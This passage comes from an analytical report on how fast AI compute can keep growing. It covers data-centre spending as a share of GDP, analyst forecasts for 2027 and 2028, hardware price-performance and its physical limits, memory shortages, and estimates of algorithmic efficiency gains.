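| 50% | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.0x a year |
| 25% | 7.3 | 11.3 | 1.7x a year |
| 12% | 20 | 30 | 1.5x a year |

The calculation depends on whether the spending is funded by the US economy or the world economy. AI data centres are concentrated in the United States, but their owners sell AI services worldwide. AI-related capex in 2026 is a little over $700 billion, or about 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. If capex grew 50% a year, it would reach 5% of world output in about six years and 10% in about eight. That is only two and a half years later than it would reach the same shares of US output.

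Faster economic growth would do even less to delay the point at which AI compute spending reaches 5% of US GDP. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of Nvidia's American income, and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Even if that made growth 7% a year instead of 5%, spending that grows 50% a year would still reach 5% of GDP in under four years.

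Raising the share from 1.4% to 10% multiplies spending by only about seven relative to the economy, however fast the share rises. A sevenfold rise in compute could supply 40 years of growth in research effort at 5% a year, but less than three years if effort had to double every year.

### Would 5% be unusual?

Historians estimate that during Britain's railway boom, railway construction took roughly 6% or 7% of national income at its peak in 1847, then fell steeply over the next few years. US spending on AI infrastructure would reach that share around the middle of 2030 if it grew 50% a year.

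The AI boom is larger and faster than any earlier boom in technology investment by almost any measure, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation*. It isn't yet the largest as a share of national income, since 1.4% is only about a fifth of the British railway peak. A share of 5% would therefore have a precedent, but 10% would be well beyond it. The world invests about a quarter of its output, so at 10% AI would take around two-fifths of all investment.

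J.P. Morgan Asset Management also points out that large, profitable companies are paying for much of the AI boom. They can absorb losses that would have bankrupted the builders in earlier booms, so spending could continue long after returns become inadequate. This makes a sudden collapse less likely, but it doesn't help spending keep rising as a share of the economy. Once a company's capex exceeds its cash flow, it has to persuade outside investors to fund its plans.

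### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasters expect the slowdown long before AI reaches 5% of output. The table includes forecasts by JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the research firms Entext and Capital Economics, all taken from *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese survey of spending forecasts. It also includes an earlier forecast by the bank UBS, taken from Read's Reuters story *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, and SemiAnalysis's forecast from November 2026.

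| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | quarterly growth close to zero by early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs | hyperscaler capex | +50%, to $1.2 trillion | |
| SemiAnalysis | AI accelerators | +60%, to $627 billion | +21%, to $758 billion |
| Entext | hyperscaler capex | about +25% | |
| UBS (July) | hyperscaler capex | +25% | +6% |
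| Morgan Stanley | cloud companies' capex | | +12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | about −10% |

The forecasters disagree most about 2027, with estimates from 25% growth to nearly 100%. Some of that gap exists because they count different companies and kinds of spending. For 2028, no forecast in the table is above 21%. UBS's 6% would already be a spending plateau, since the economy grows about that fast. Morgan Stanley's 12% would be close to one, because spending's share of the economy would take more than ten years to double.

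JPMorgan's longer forecast also implies that spending will plateau. The bank expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data centre capacity from 2027 through 2031 for $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same amount it expects companies to spend in 2027. If the two figures cover the same kinds of spending, capex would stay flat for four years after 2027 while the economy kept growing. AI spending would then peak at about 1.1% of world output.

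These forecasts may be too low. In July, UBS expected hyperscaler capex of $673 billion in 2026, and three months later the four largest companies' plans added up to as much as 10% more. UBS's growth rates implied about $840 billion for 2027, far below Goldman Sachs's $1.2 trillion, although Goldman Sachs may be counting more companies. Forecasters who underestimated the boom while it was speeding up could also be predicting its end too early.

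On the other hand, the most recent large revision was downward. In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of accelerator spending by 19% for 2027, 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030. It now expects this spending to grow only 5% in 2029 and 16% in 2030, when it would reach $923 billion. If all US spending on AI infrastructure followed the same path, it would equal about 2.7% of GDP in 2030.

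### Fewer chips or cheaper ones?

Forecast spending can fall because buyers are expected to get fewer chips, pay less for each one, or both. Only getting fewer chips reduces the number of AI researchers.

Most of the 40% cut in spending in SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2030 comes from lower prices. 456X Semi-AI compares the cut with two measures of volume. The total area of silicon in the chips falls by only 15%, and the amount of high-bandwidth memory by 12%. If silicon area measures the number of chips, spending per unit of area must fall by about 29%, since 0.85 × 0.71 is about 0.60. Lower prices then account for about two-thirds of the cut and fewer chips for about one-third. If memory is used instead, lower prices account for about three-quarters.

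In the forecast for 2028, by contrast, spending falls by 28% and memory by 30%, so measured by memory, the whole cut comes from buyers getting fewer chips. One likely reason is that data centres will not be ready for them. The forecast therefore has a real shortfall in computing power in 2028, most of which disappears by 2030.

The 29% price cut for 2030 reflects both cheaper chips and buyers switching to cheaper suppliers, so not every chip's price falls by that much. Eastmoney's *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis lowered its expected price for Nvidia's Feynman chip from about $110,000 to $98,000, and for Feynman's successor from about $191,000 to $118,000. SemiAnalysis also expects Nvidia to lose customers, and it reduced its forecast of Nvidia's 2030 computing revenue by 66%. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026)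 reports that Broadcom's forecast revenue from custom AI chips falls by 11% while the number of chips stays the same, because cheaper memory lowers their price.

Even after the revision, total silicon area grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows 21% and 5%. Compute additions could therefore keep growing quickly for a year or two after spending slows. But part of the difference comes from lower profit margins, which sellers can't keep cutting forever.

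### Is demand already weakening?

SemiAnalysis gave three reasons for cutting its forecast of new compute. The amount of yearly revenue that the leading AI developers were adding grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders and shareholders became more cautious, especially about projects without a hyperscaler as a customer. The US midterm elections also delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity that was due to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. SemiAnalysis considers the first two reasons more important. It lowered the forecast to an amount that developers' revenue could realistically pay for.

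Companies that rent out chips have reported strong demand. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, quotes the head of CoreWeave as saying in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". CoreWeave's prices for older chips had risen 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9% of the time.

Other reports describe a sudden surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that sellers have recently had more Nvidia chips than they had customers for. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on some of SpaceX's older H200s, according to Eastmoney. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres.

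Both sets of reports can be accurate. CoreWeave sells much of its capacity under long contracts, so its results reflect decisions customers made months earlier, whereas rents on small clusters respond within weeks. The surplus may also come more from rising supply than from weaker demand. Ma (2026), in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！*, reports that new American export restrictions could leave more chips in the US market just as Google and Amazon increase production of their own. SemiAnalysis stressed that its revision didn't mean a large fall in demand for AI compute. A few weeks of falling rents are weak evidence about 2028, but they make another year of 80% growth in spending harder to finance.

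### How much can companies borrow?

In August, J.P. Morgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more in high-grade bonds, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). It attributed the recent weakness of AI bonds to investors asking for higher returns, and saw no sign that the market was full. In November, it forecast that AI companies would issue $450 billion of such bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. At $450 billion a year, the $1.7 trillion would last nearly four years. If borrowing grew 50% a year instead, that capacity would run out during the third year.

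By November, JPMorgan thought that the debt market was close to its capacity and that borrowing alone could not pay for the boom. It estimated that AI would need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from the companies' own cash flow. Borrowing capacity can grow if AI revenue does, so spending growth depends increasingly on what customers pay for AI, as SemiAnalysis assumes.

### The case for spending far more

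If AI could do most human work, today's spending might be much too low. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, calculates how much would be worth investing if people knew what AI would be able to do. In the model, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output, though Epoch AI called that result dubious.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has three parts, each feeding the next. First, investment buys compute and pays for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Second, this compute automates work. More compute for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more compute for running models provides more digital workers for each task. Third, automation raises the economy's output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

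Returns in this model fall much more slowly than in an ordinary investment boom. When a country builds more factories without adding workers, each new factory adds less than the last because fewer people are available to run it. AI that can do people's work removes that limit, since buying compute adds workers as well as machines. The potential savings are also large, because workers earn about half of world output, or roughly $60 trillion a year. If $25 trillion of investment automated a sixth of that work, it would save about $10 trillion a year and repay its cost in two and a half years, ignoring the cost of running the AI.

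The largest weakness of *GATE* as a forecast is its assumption that a single planner with perfect foresight chooses how much the world invests to maximise everyone's consumption over time. The planner knows in advance how much compute each degree of automation requires. Real investors don't know this, and could lose almost everything if AI stopped improving just short of being able to replace workers. According to the paper, an optional version of the model that includes this uncertainty should produce more moderate investment.

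The planner also counts gains that investors would never receive. If AI companies compete fiercely, most of the $10 trillion a year in the example would go to their customers as lower prices. *GATE* leaves out market structure to avoid arbitrary assumptions about it, but that structure determines how much a company can afford to spend on chips.

Other simplifications could change the result. The model includes costs for expanding compute too quickly, but Epoch AI notes that the model doesn't explicitly represent projects that must wait for one another. It also leaves out the supply of training data and doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. If robots lag far behind AI that works on a computer, a large part of the $60 trillion will stay out of reach for longer.

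*GATE* is therefore much better evidence about what AI could be worth than about what investors will pay. Companies are spending about 3% of the amount that is optimal in its model. It does show that AI spending needn't stop at the railway peak, because a technology that replaces labour in general could justify spending a much larger share of output than one that moves goods and passengers. But investors probably wouldn't finance spending on that scale until they saw AI replacing a lot of paid work.

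### Why investors may go more slowly

Epoch AI has also argued that compute growth will slow even if AI keeps improving. Investors who are unsure about returns prefer to invest some money, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to invest more. Investing in steps costs much less if AI disappoints, but each step takes time. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

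Larger investments also have a longer lead time, which Epoch AI defines as the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent $30 million of compute almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion needs a new leading-edge chip factory, which takes four to five years. From $30 million to $300 billion, a 10,000-fold increase, the lead time grows by about four and a half years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

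Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of compute in mid-2025 and was increasing it 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of compute by about 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to take until about 2035, which means average growth of about 1.5x a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold increase, so it adds less than two years to the lead time of any one project. The total delay is five years because each round of investment starts only after the results of the previous one are in, so the delays add up.

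Lead times could be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such a project would normally take a year or two, and governments or companies could pay heavily for similar speed elsewhere. Better tests of what a model is worth would let investors commit money before the previous round had paid off. Epoch AI thought it plausible that the effect was half as large as its estimate.

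The predicted slowdown hasn't happened so far. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 were three times its 2025 spending on compute, which is faster growth than before Epoch AI made the argument. Investors evidently didn't wait for each round to pay off. The argument seems to fit the slowdown that forecasters now expect better than it fits spending so far, since it implies disappointing revenue, cautious lenders and late data centres. Long lead times can also hide a slowdown. JPMorgan points out that much of the money companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028, so spending could keep rising for a year after investors lose enthusiasm.

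Shortages of chip factories, electricity, building permits or skilled workers could slow spending sooner, whatever investors want.

Even the slower growth in Epoch AI's example couldn't last long for the industry as a whole. If all US spending on AI infrastructure grew 1.5x a year for ten years, it would rise from 1.4% of GDP to about half. At that rate, it would pass a tenth of GDP in the early 2030s. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, spending will probably begin to plateau between 2028, when most forecasters expect its growth to fall sharply, and the early 2030s.

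## How fast does hardware improve for each dollar spent?

Once spending on AI compute levels off, the compute stock can keep growing quickly only if each dollar buys more computing power every year. Hardware price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of chips buys after inflation, has grown about 40% to 50% a year since 2023. Some of the improvements behind that growth can't happen again, so 20% to 40% a year is a more plausible range for the 2030s.

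### Computing power per dollar

The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is that hardware performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. Epoch AI divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 kinds of chip from 2023 through 2025.

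Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The three years of data include only one such switch, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate. Epoch AI got its figure by fitting a trend line to all twelve quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 1.40x a year.

The growth rate also depends on how performance is measured. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the GB300 scores higher than the GB200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead, as in H100-equivalents, gives growth of about 1.40x a year from the same data.

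A much longer series gives nearly the same result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025, and finds that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year, before adjusting for inflation. Release prices are hard to establish because large buyers negotiate their own deals. About a third of the chips had no usable price.

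| Estimate | Chips and period | Growth in computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, current | AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | 1.49x a year |
| Same data, GB300 at 8-bit speed | AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | 1.40x a year |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 1.41x a year |
| Epoch AI, earlier | Leading AI chips | 1.30x a year |

Epoch AI published the figure of 1.30x when it launched its hardware database. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why this figure is lower than theirs. Epoch AI's earlier studies covered 170 devices, many of them little used, and treated circuits built specially for AI as a separate category. For chips that AI companies buy, about 1.4x is the better estimate, and it is close to the 1.35x used in the estimates of spending growth above.

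Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew much more slowly, by only about 8% a year. If bandwidth alone limited how many AI researchers a chip could run, and models stayed the same size, a dollar would buy about 8% more researchers each year. Over the past year, though, memory has improved much faster, according to the Inference Performance Index.

### Computing power per watt

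Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that computing power per watt has doubled every two years. Epoch AI now gives both 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but these are inconsistent because the latter implies growth of only 29% a year. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020, an improvement of 32% a year, which is between the two rates.

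Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 55% a year for the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, but their data include the introduction of special circuits for AI, which abruptly raised performance per watt. About 30% to 40% a year is a safer estimate. Nvidia's newest chips may improve more slowly than that. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), Rubin isn't clearly more efficient per joule than Blackwell, because it draws about 2 kilowatts per chip, up from about 1.

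Better chips also reduce only part of a data centre's electricity use. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share at about 40%, with the rest going to other computing equipment, cooling and losses. If the chips needed half as much power for a given computation and nothing else changed, the site's consumption would fall by only about 20%.

### Where the gains come from

Denser transistors are the oldest source of improvement. Manufacturers moved from 28-nanometre to 3-nanometre chips between 2012 and 2025, according to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), which argues that this alone could not have met the demand for AI computing. Density can keep rising, but more slowly and with ever more research effort. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates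 shrinks from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037. If spacing shrank equally in both directions, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. Manufacturers would have to stack transistors to do much better.

Making chips larger adds little to computing power per dollar, because doubling the silicon roughly doubles both the speed and the manufacturing cost. An H100 chip is 814 square millimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one step, so Nvidia built Blackwell from two pieces of silicon joined together.

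Specialised circuits brought a much larger gain. In 2017, Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Each one did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, while an ordinary core did one. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Tensor Cores and 16-bit arithmetic together made chips roughly ten times faster at AI work. Designers can still remove circuits that AI doesn't need, as Nvidia has done by cutting back the 64-bit units that scientific simulations use, but this can't go on for long. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, an H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. A perfectly specialised chip would therefore do only about ten times as many operations per transistor, and real chips would gain less because they need control circuits.

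Packaging and memory offer more room for improvement, because moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues put the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules and that of reading one bit from memory at about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as performing one operation on it. Placing memory closer to the processor shortens the wires, and engineers can repeat this improvement several times, though high-bandwidth memory is expensive.

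Growth of 41% a year for 18 years multiplies price-performance by about 470. Without the one-time tenfold gain from Tensor Cores and 16-bit arithmetic, the increase would have been roughly 47-fold, or about 24% a year. Growth could fall to about that rate if there is no new one-time gain of that size.

### How lower precision runs out

A chip that stores each number in fewer bits can process more numbers at once. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. It also halves the data the chip has to read from memory, which helps just as much when memory bandwidth is the limit.

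| Bits per number | Possible values | Operations per second | Memory for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 1x | 2,000 gigabytes |
| 8 | 256 | 2x | 1,000 gigabytes |
| 4 | 16 | 4x | 500 gigabytes |
| 2 | 4 | 8x | 250 gigabytes |
| 1 | 2 | 16x | 125 gigabytes |

Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. That is about ten doublings. Two came from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, and another from a feature that skips zeros, which works only if half of the numbers in each small group are zero. The other seven came partly from larger and more expensive chips.

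Over those eight years, lower precision alone contributed about 19% a year. From 4 bits, precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1, which leaves each number with two possible values. Even if models worked at 1 bit, the remaining gain would be only fourfold. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call further decreases implausible.

Most of the gain from lower precision isn't included in the 1.49x trend, because Epoch AI's performance measure stays the same when hardware does twice as many operations on half as many bits. Companies that moved their models from 16 bits to 4 got a fourfold improvement on top of the trend, and they shouldn't expect another.

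### What buyers pay

Buyers pay for the seller's profit as well as the chip. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4%, meaning that production costs came to only 26.6% of revenue. The margin covers the whole company, but it gives an idea of how far prices could fall. The price follows from

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At that margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $37,600. If competition reduced the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $20,000, and a dollar would buy 1.88 times as much computing power. If this happened over five years while the technology improved 1.3x a year, price-performance would grow nearly 1.5x a year and then go back to 1.3x, because a margin that stays at 50% lowers the price no further. Even selling at cost would give a gain of only 3.8x, equal to about four years of progress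 at 1.4x a year.

Nvidia's margin was 74.6% a year earlier, so falling margins explain little of the recent growth. They could matter more if buyers switch to other suppliers. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. This overstates the TPU's advantage, because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. The price drop that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2030, about 29% per unit of silicon, would also be a one-time gain, equal to about one year of technical progress.

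For now, a shortage of memory is pushing costs up. Making high-bandwidth memory uses production capacity that would otherwise go to ordinary memory chips (DRAM). TrendForce (2026) forecast in May that the DRAM market would quadruple in 2026, to $619 billion, mainly because of higher prices. S&P Global (2026) reports a forecast that Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM will more than double.

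So far, only part of this increase has reached AI chips. Stock News' *TrendForce Forecasts Sustained DRAM Shortage* (2026) explains that manufacturers negotiate high-bandwidth memory prices once a year, so contracts lag behind the market. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that high-bandwidth memory sold for about the same price as ordinary DRAM, though it cost roughly three times as much to make. Manufacturers have little reason to keep the price so low, and TechInsights expects it to rise above that of ordinary DRAM.

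Suppose memory makes up a quarter of a chip's price and its cost doubles. If the seller passes on only the extra cost, the chip's price rises by 25% and a dollar buys 20% less computing power, which sets price-performance back by about eight months. Nvidia has also responded by using less memory. In August, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had halved the capacity of one kind of memory in its Vera Rubin modules and was considering lower specifications for Rubin Ultra. Either change could reduce the number of AI researchers each chip can run.

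The shortage could last for several years. IDC (2026) expects it to continue beyond 2027 in key parts of the market, and Mujtaba, in *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027*, expects normal prices no earlier than the end of 2028. Price-performance may therefore improve more slowly than the technology does until then, and faster afterwards as memory gets cheaper. That rebound could come just as spending reaches its plateau, in which case price-performance would grow faster in the first years of the plateau than in the long run.

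### When electricity becomes the main cost

Electricity is still cheap compared with chips. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years, at 700 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000. If chips use 40% of the site's power, each chip's share of the full electricity bill is about $7,700, or a quarter of its price.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could support 7 million digital workers. That is roughly 15 workers per H100, so each worker needs about 120 watts. Per worker, electricity costs 29 cents a day and the chip costs about $1.13 a day. The ratio of the two costs doesn't depend on the number of workers per chip.

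If chips became free but no more power-efficient, the daily cost would fall fivefold, from $1.42 to the 29 cents spent on electricity, and no further. In the long run, if the electricity price stays constant, the number of AI researchers that a dollar supports can't grow faster than computing power per watt. If computing power grows 1.4x a year per dollar and 1.3x per watt, electricity overtakes chips as the larger cost after about 18 years. If power efficiency stopped improving, this would happen after only four years.

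Power efficiency also affects what companies pay up front. Epoch AI's chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings, and much of that cost depends on how much electricity the chips use, because they need cooling and power equipment. If chips are half of a data centre's cost and the other half is proportional to the chips' electricity use, then at the same two growth rates, a dollar spent on the whole data centre buys about 1.35x as much computing power each year as the year before.

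### How far are chips from their physical limits?

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the current chip technology, could become. They added the energy that one operation needs to switch transistors to the energy it needs to charge the wires between them. For transistors, they started from Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. They multiplied it by at least ten so that the chip would work reliably, and then by the number of transistors that one operation switches, between 30 and 3,000. For wires, the energy depends on their length, their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves three-quarters of the energy.

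Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with an even chance that improvement stops sooner. They summarize the plausible range as 50-fold to 1,000-fold. The next table converts this into years, counting from the H100's release in 2022.

| Room for improvement over the H100 | Computing power per watt grows 1.3x a year | 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
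| 50x | 15 years, until 2037 | 12 years, until 2034 |
| 207x | 20 years, until 2043 | 16 years, until 2038 |
| 1,000x | 26 years, until 2049 | 21 years, until 2043 |

Other researchers expect efficiency gains to end sooner. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation and says progress is already flattening. An H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so only a sevenfold gain would remain. But that minimum can't apply to every kind of arithmetic, because Nvidia's B300 uses only about 80 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, according to the specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues list. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites a roadmap in which the energy of a single logic signal stops falling around 2030. After that,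 any gains would have to come from circuits that need fewer signals or shorter wires.

The limit on computing power per dollar is further away than the limit per watt, because chips can also get cheaper. If efficiency rose 207-fold and chips became free, which would add a fivefold gain, the cost of computing would fall about 1,000-fold. That would take about 20 years at 1.4x a year. *GATE* allows a 100,000-fold gain, enough for 34 years at the same rate. Its limit is higher partly because it uses the limit for 4-bit arithmetic and an electricity price equivalent to one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the price Ho and colleagues assume.

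A different technology could improve efficiency further than CMOS can. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about three million times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond that limit. The human brain is about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as today's AI hardware, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, which means that much more efficient hardware is physically possible. But nobody knows how to manufacture it, and a replacement for CMOS may not be ready by the time CMOS stops improving.

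Even growth of 1.2x a year is well above the 5% a year needed to hold technological progress steady, as long as it lasts. A 207-fold gain would take about 109 years at 5% a year, but only about 20 years at 1.3x a year.

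## Do algorithms keep improving when compute grows slowly?

Better algorithms can raise the number of AI researchers even if the chip stock stops growing. Algorithms have recently improved by about 3x a year, much faster than hardware. But the compute and staff that laboratories use to develop them have also grown fast, and that growth would slow sharply if spending plateaued. Algorithms might then improve by about 1.3x a year, though anything from 1.1x to 2x is plausible.

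### Two kinds of efficiency

Training efficiency is measured by how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with a third of the compute, training efficiency has tripled. Running efficiency is measured by how much compute a trained model needs to do a fixed task equally well. The number of AI researchers that can be run depends directly on running efficiency and only indirectly on training efficiency.

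Training efficiency and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more training compute, but these models take much more compute to run because they produce so many tokens. Conversely, if a developer halves a model's parameters and makes up for the loss by training on four times as much data, generating each token takes half as much compute, but training takes twice as much.

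Researchers estimate training efficiency mainly by comparing models from different years. They fit a curve that predicts performance from a model's training compute and its date, and treat the improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. They can also retrain a model without a particular improvement and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well. Running efficiency is harder to observe because companies rarely say how much compute their models use, so most estimates start from prices.

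### Estimates for training

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an improvement of 2.8x a year and about 22,000-fold in total.

That estimate covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Later estimates often include post-training, the further training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated 3.5x a year for both stages together, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9x to 37x. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anson Ho's 2026 estimate of 10x a year.

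Some estimates are higher still. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3x to 60x a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3x in its projections, although it cites an estimate of about 6x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks more directly by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found only a few, with yearly gains from 2x to 400x and a median of about 10x, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

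Algorithmic progress in leading models is hard to measure, partly because outsiders don't know how much compute developers have used to train most of them since 2024. It is easier to track how much training is needed to reach an older level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 on predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5x a year.

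### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by testing the improvements behind it. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplied together, the savings would have made training 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9x. Allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, raise the total to about 76x, or only 1.5x a year over eleven years.

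Most of the remaining gain appears only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a gain of 352x from the early transformers alone. A better balance between model size and data added 3.7x, and smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

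The 22,000-fold gain is a long extrapolation, because the paper's largest model had only 29 million parameters. Spread over the same eleven years, the gain is 2.5x a year, not far below the 2024 estimate. Measured efficiency can also rise simply because training runs get larger, and this result is more important for a plateau.

In one of their examples, developers keep training the same kind of model, a "mixture of experts" transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token, with 4.1x more compute every year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, though nobody has improved the algorithm, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x. If training compute grew only 1.4x a year, the same relationship would reduce the 63% to about 12%. Neither the 63% nor the 12% represents a saving for developers, because they no longer use LSTMs.

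### What falling prices measure

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions was falling by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

The newer average of 13x a year comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could answer 75% of the questions on a hard science exam at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents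 per question.

The price of a given level of AI capability falls by 75x a year when AI first reaches that level, but by only 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In that case, much of the early price drop comes from lower profits and doesn't let a chip run more copies.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They calculated the cost of running whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025, so their figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They also analyzed open models, which anyone can download and run, separately. Competition should keep the price of open models close to the cost of running them, so if prices fall faster across all models, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. They estimated the contribution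 of algorithms by dividing the fall in open-model prices by the improvement in hardware.

| Cause of the yearly fall in price | PhD-level science | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking margins | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Algorithms, including distillation | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| All causes together | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The two estimates for algorithms are close, but each is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for science runs from 1.5x to 6.8x. Both also cover only models that offered the best value when they were released. Among all open models, algorithms contributed 1.9x a year in mathematics and nothing in science, where prices fell more slowly than hardware costs.

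Roodman's data give some support for a figure near 3x. Dividing the 4.7x yearly price fall at two years by 1.4x for hardware improvement leaves about 3.4x. By then, competition has probably removed most of the launch premium.

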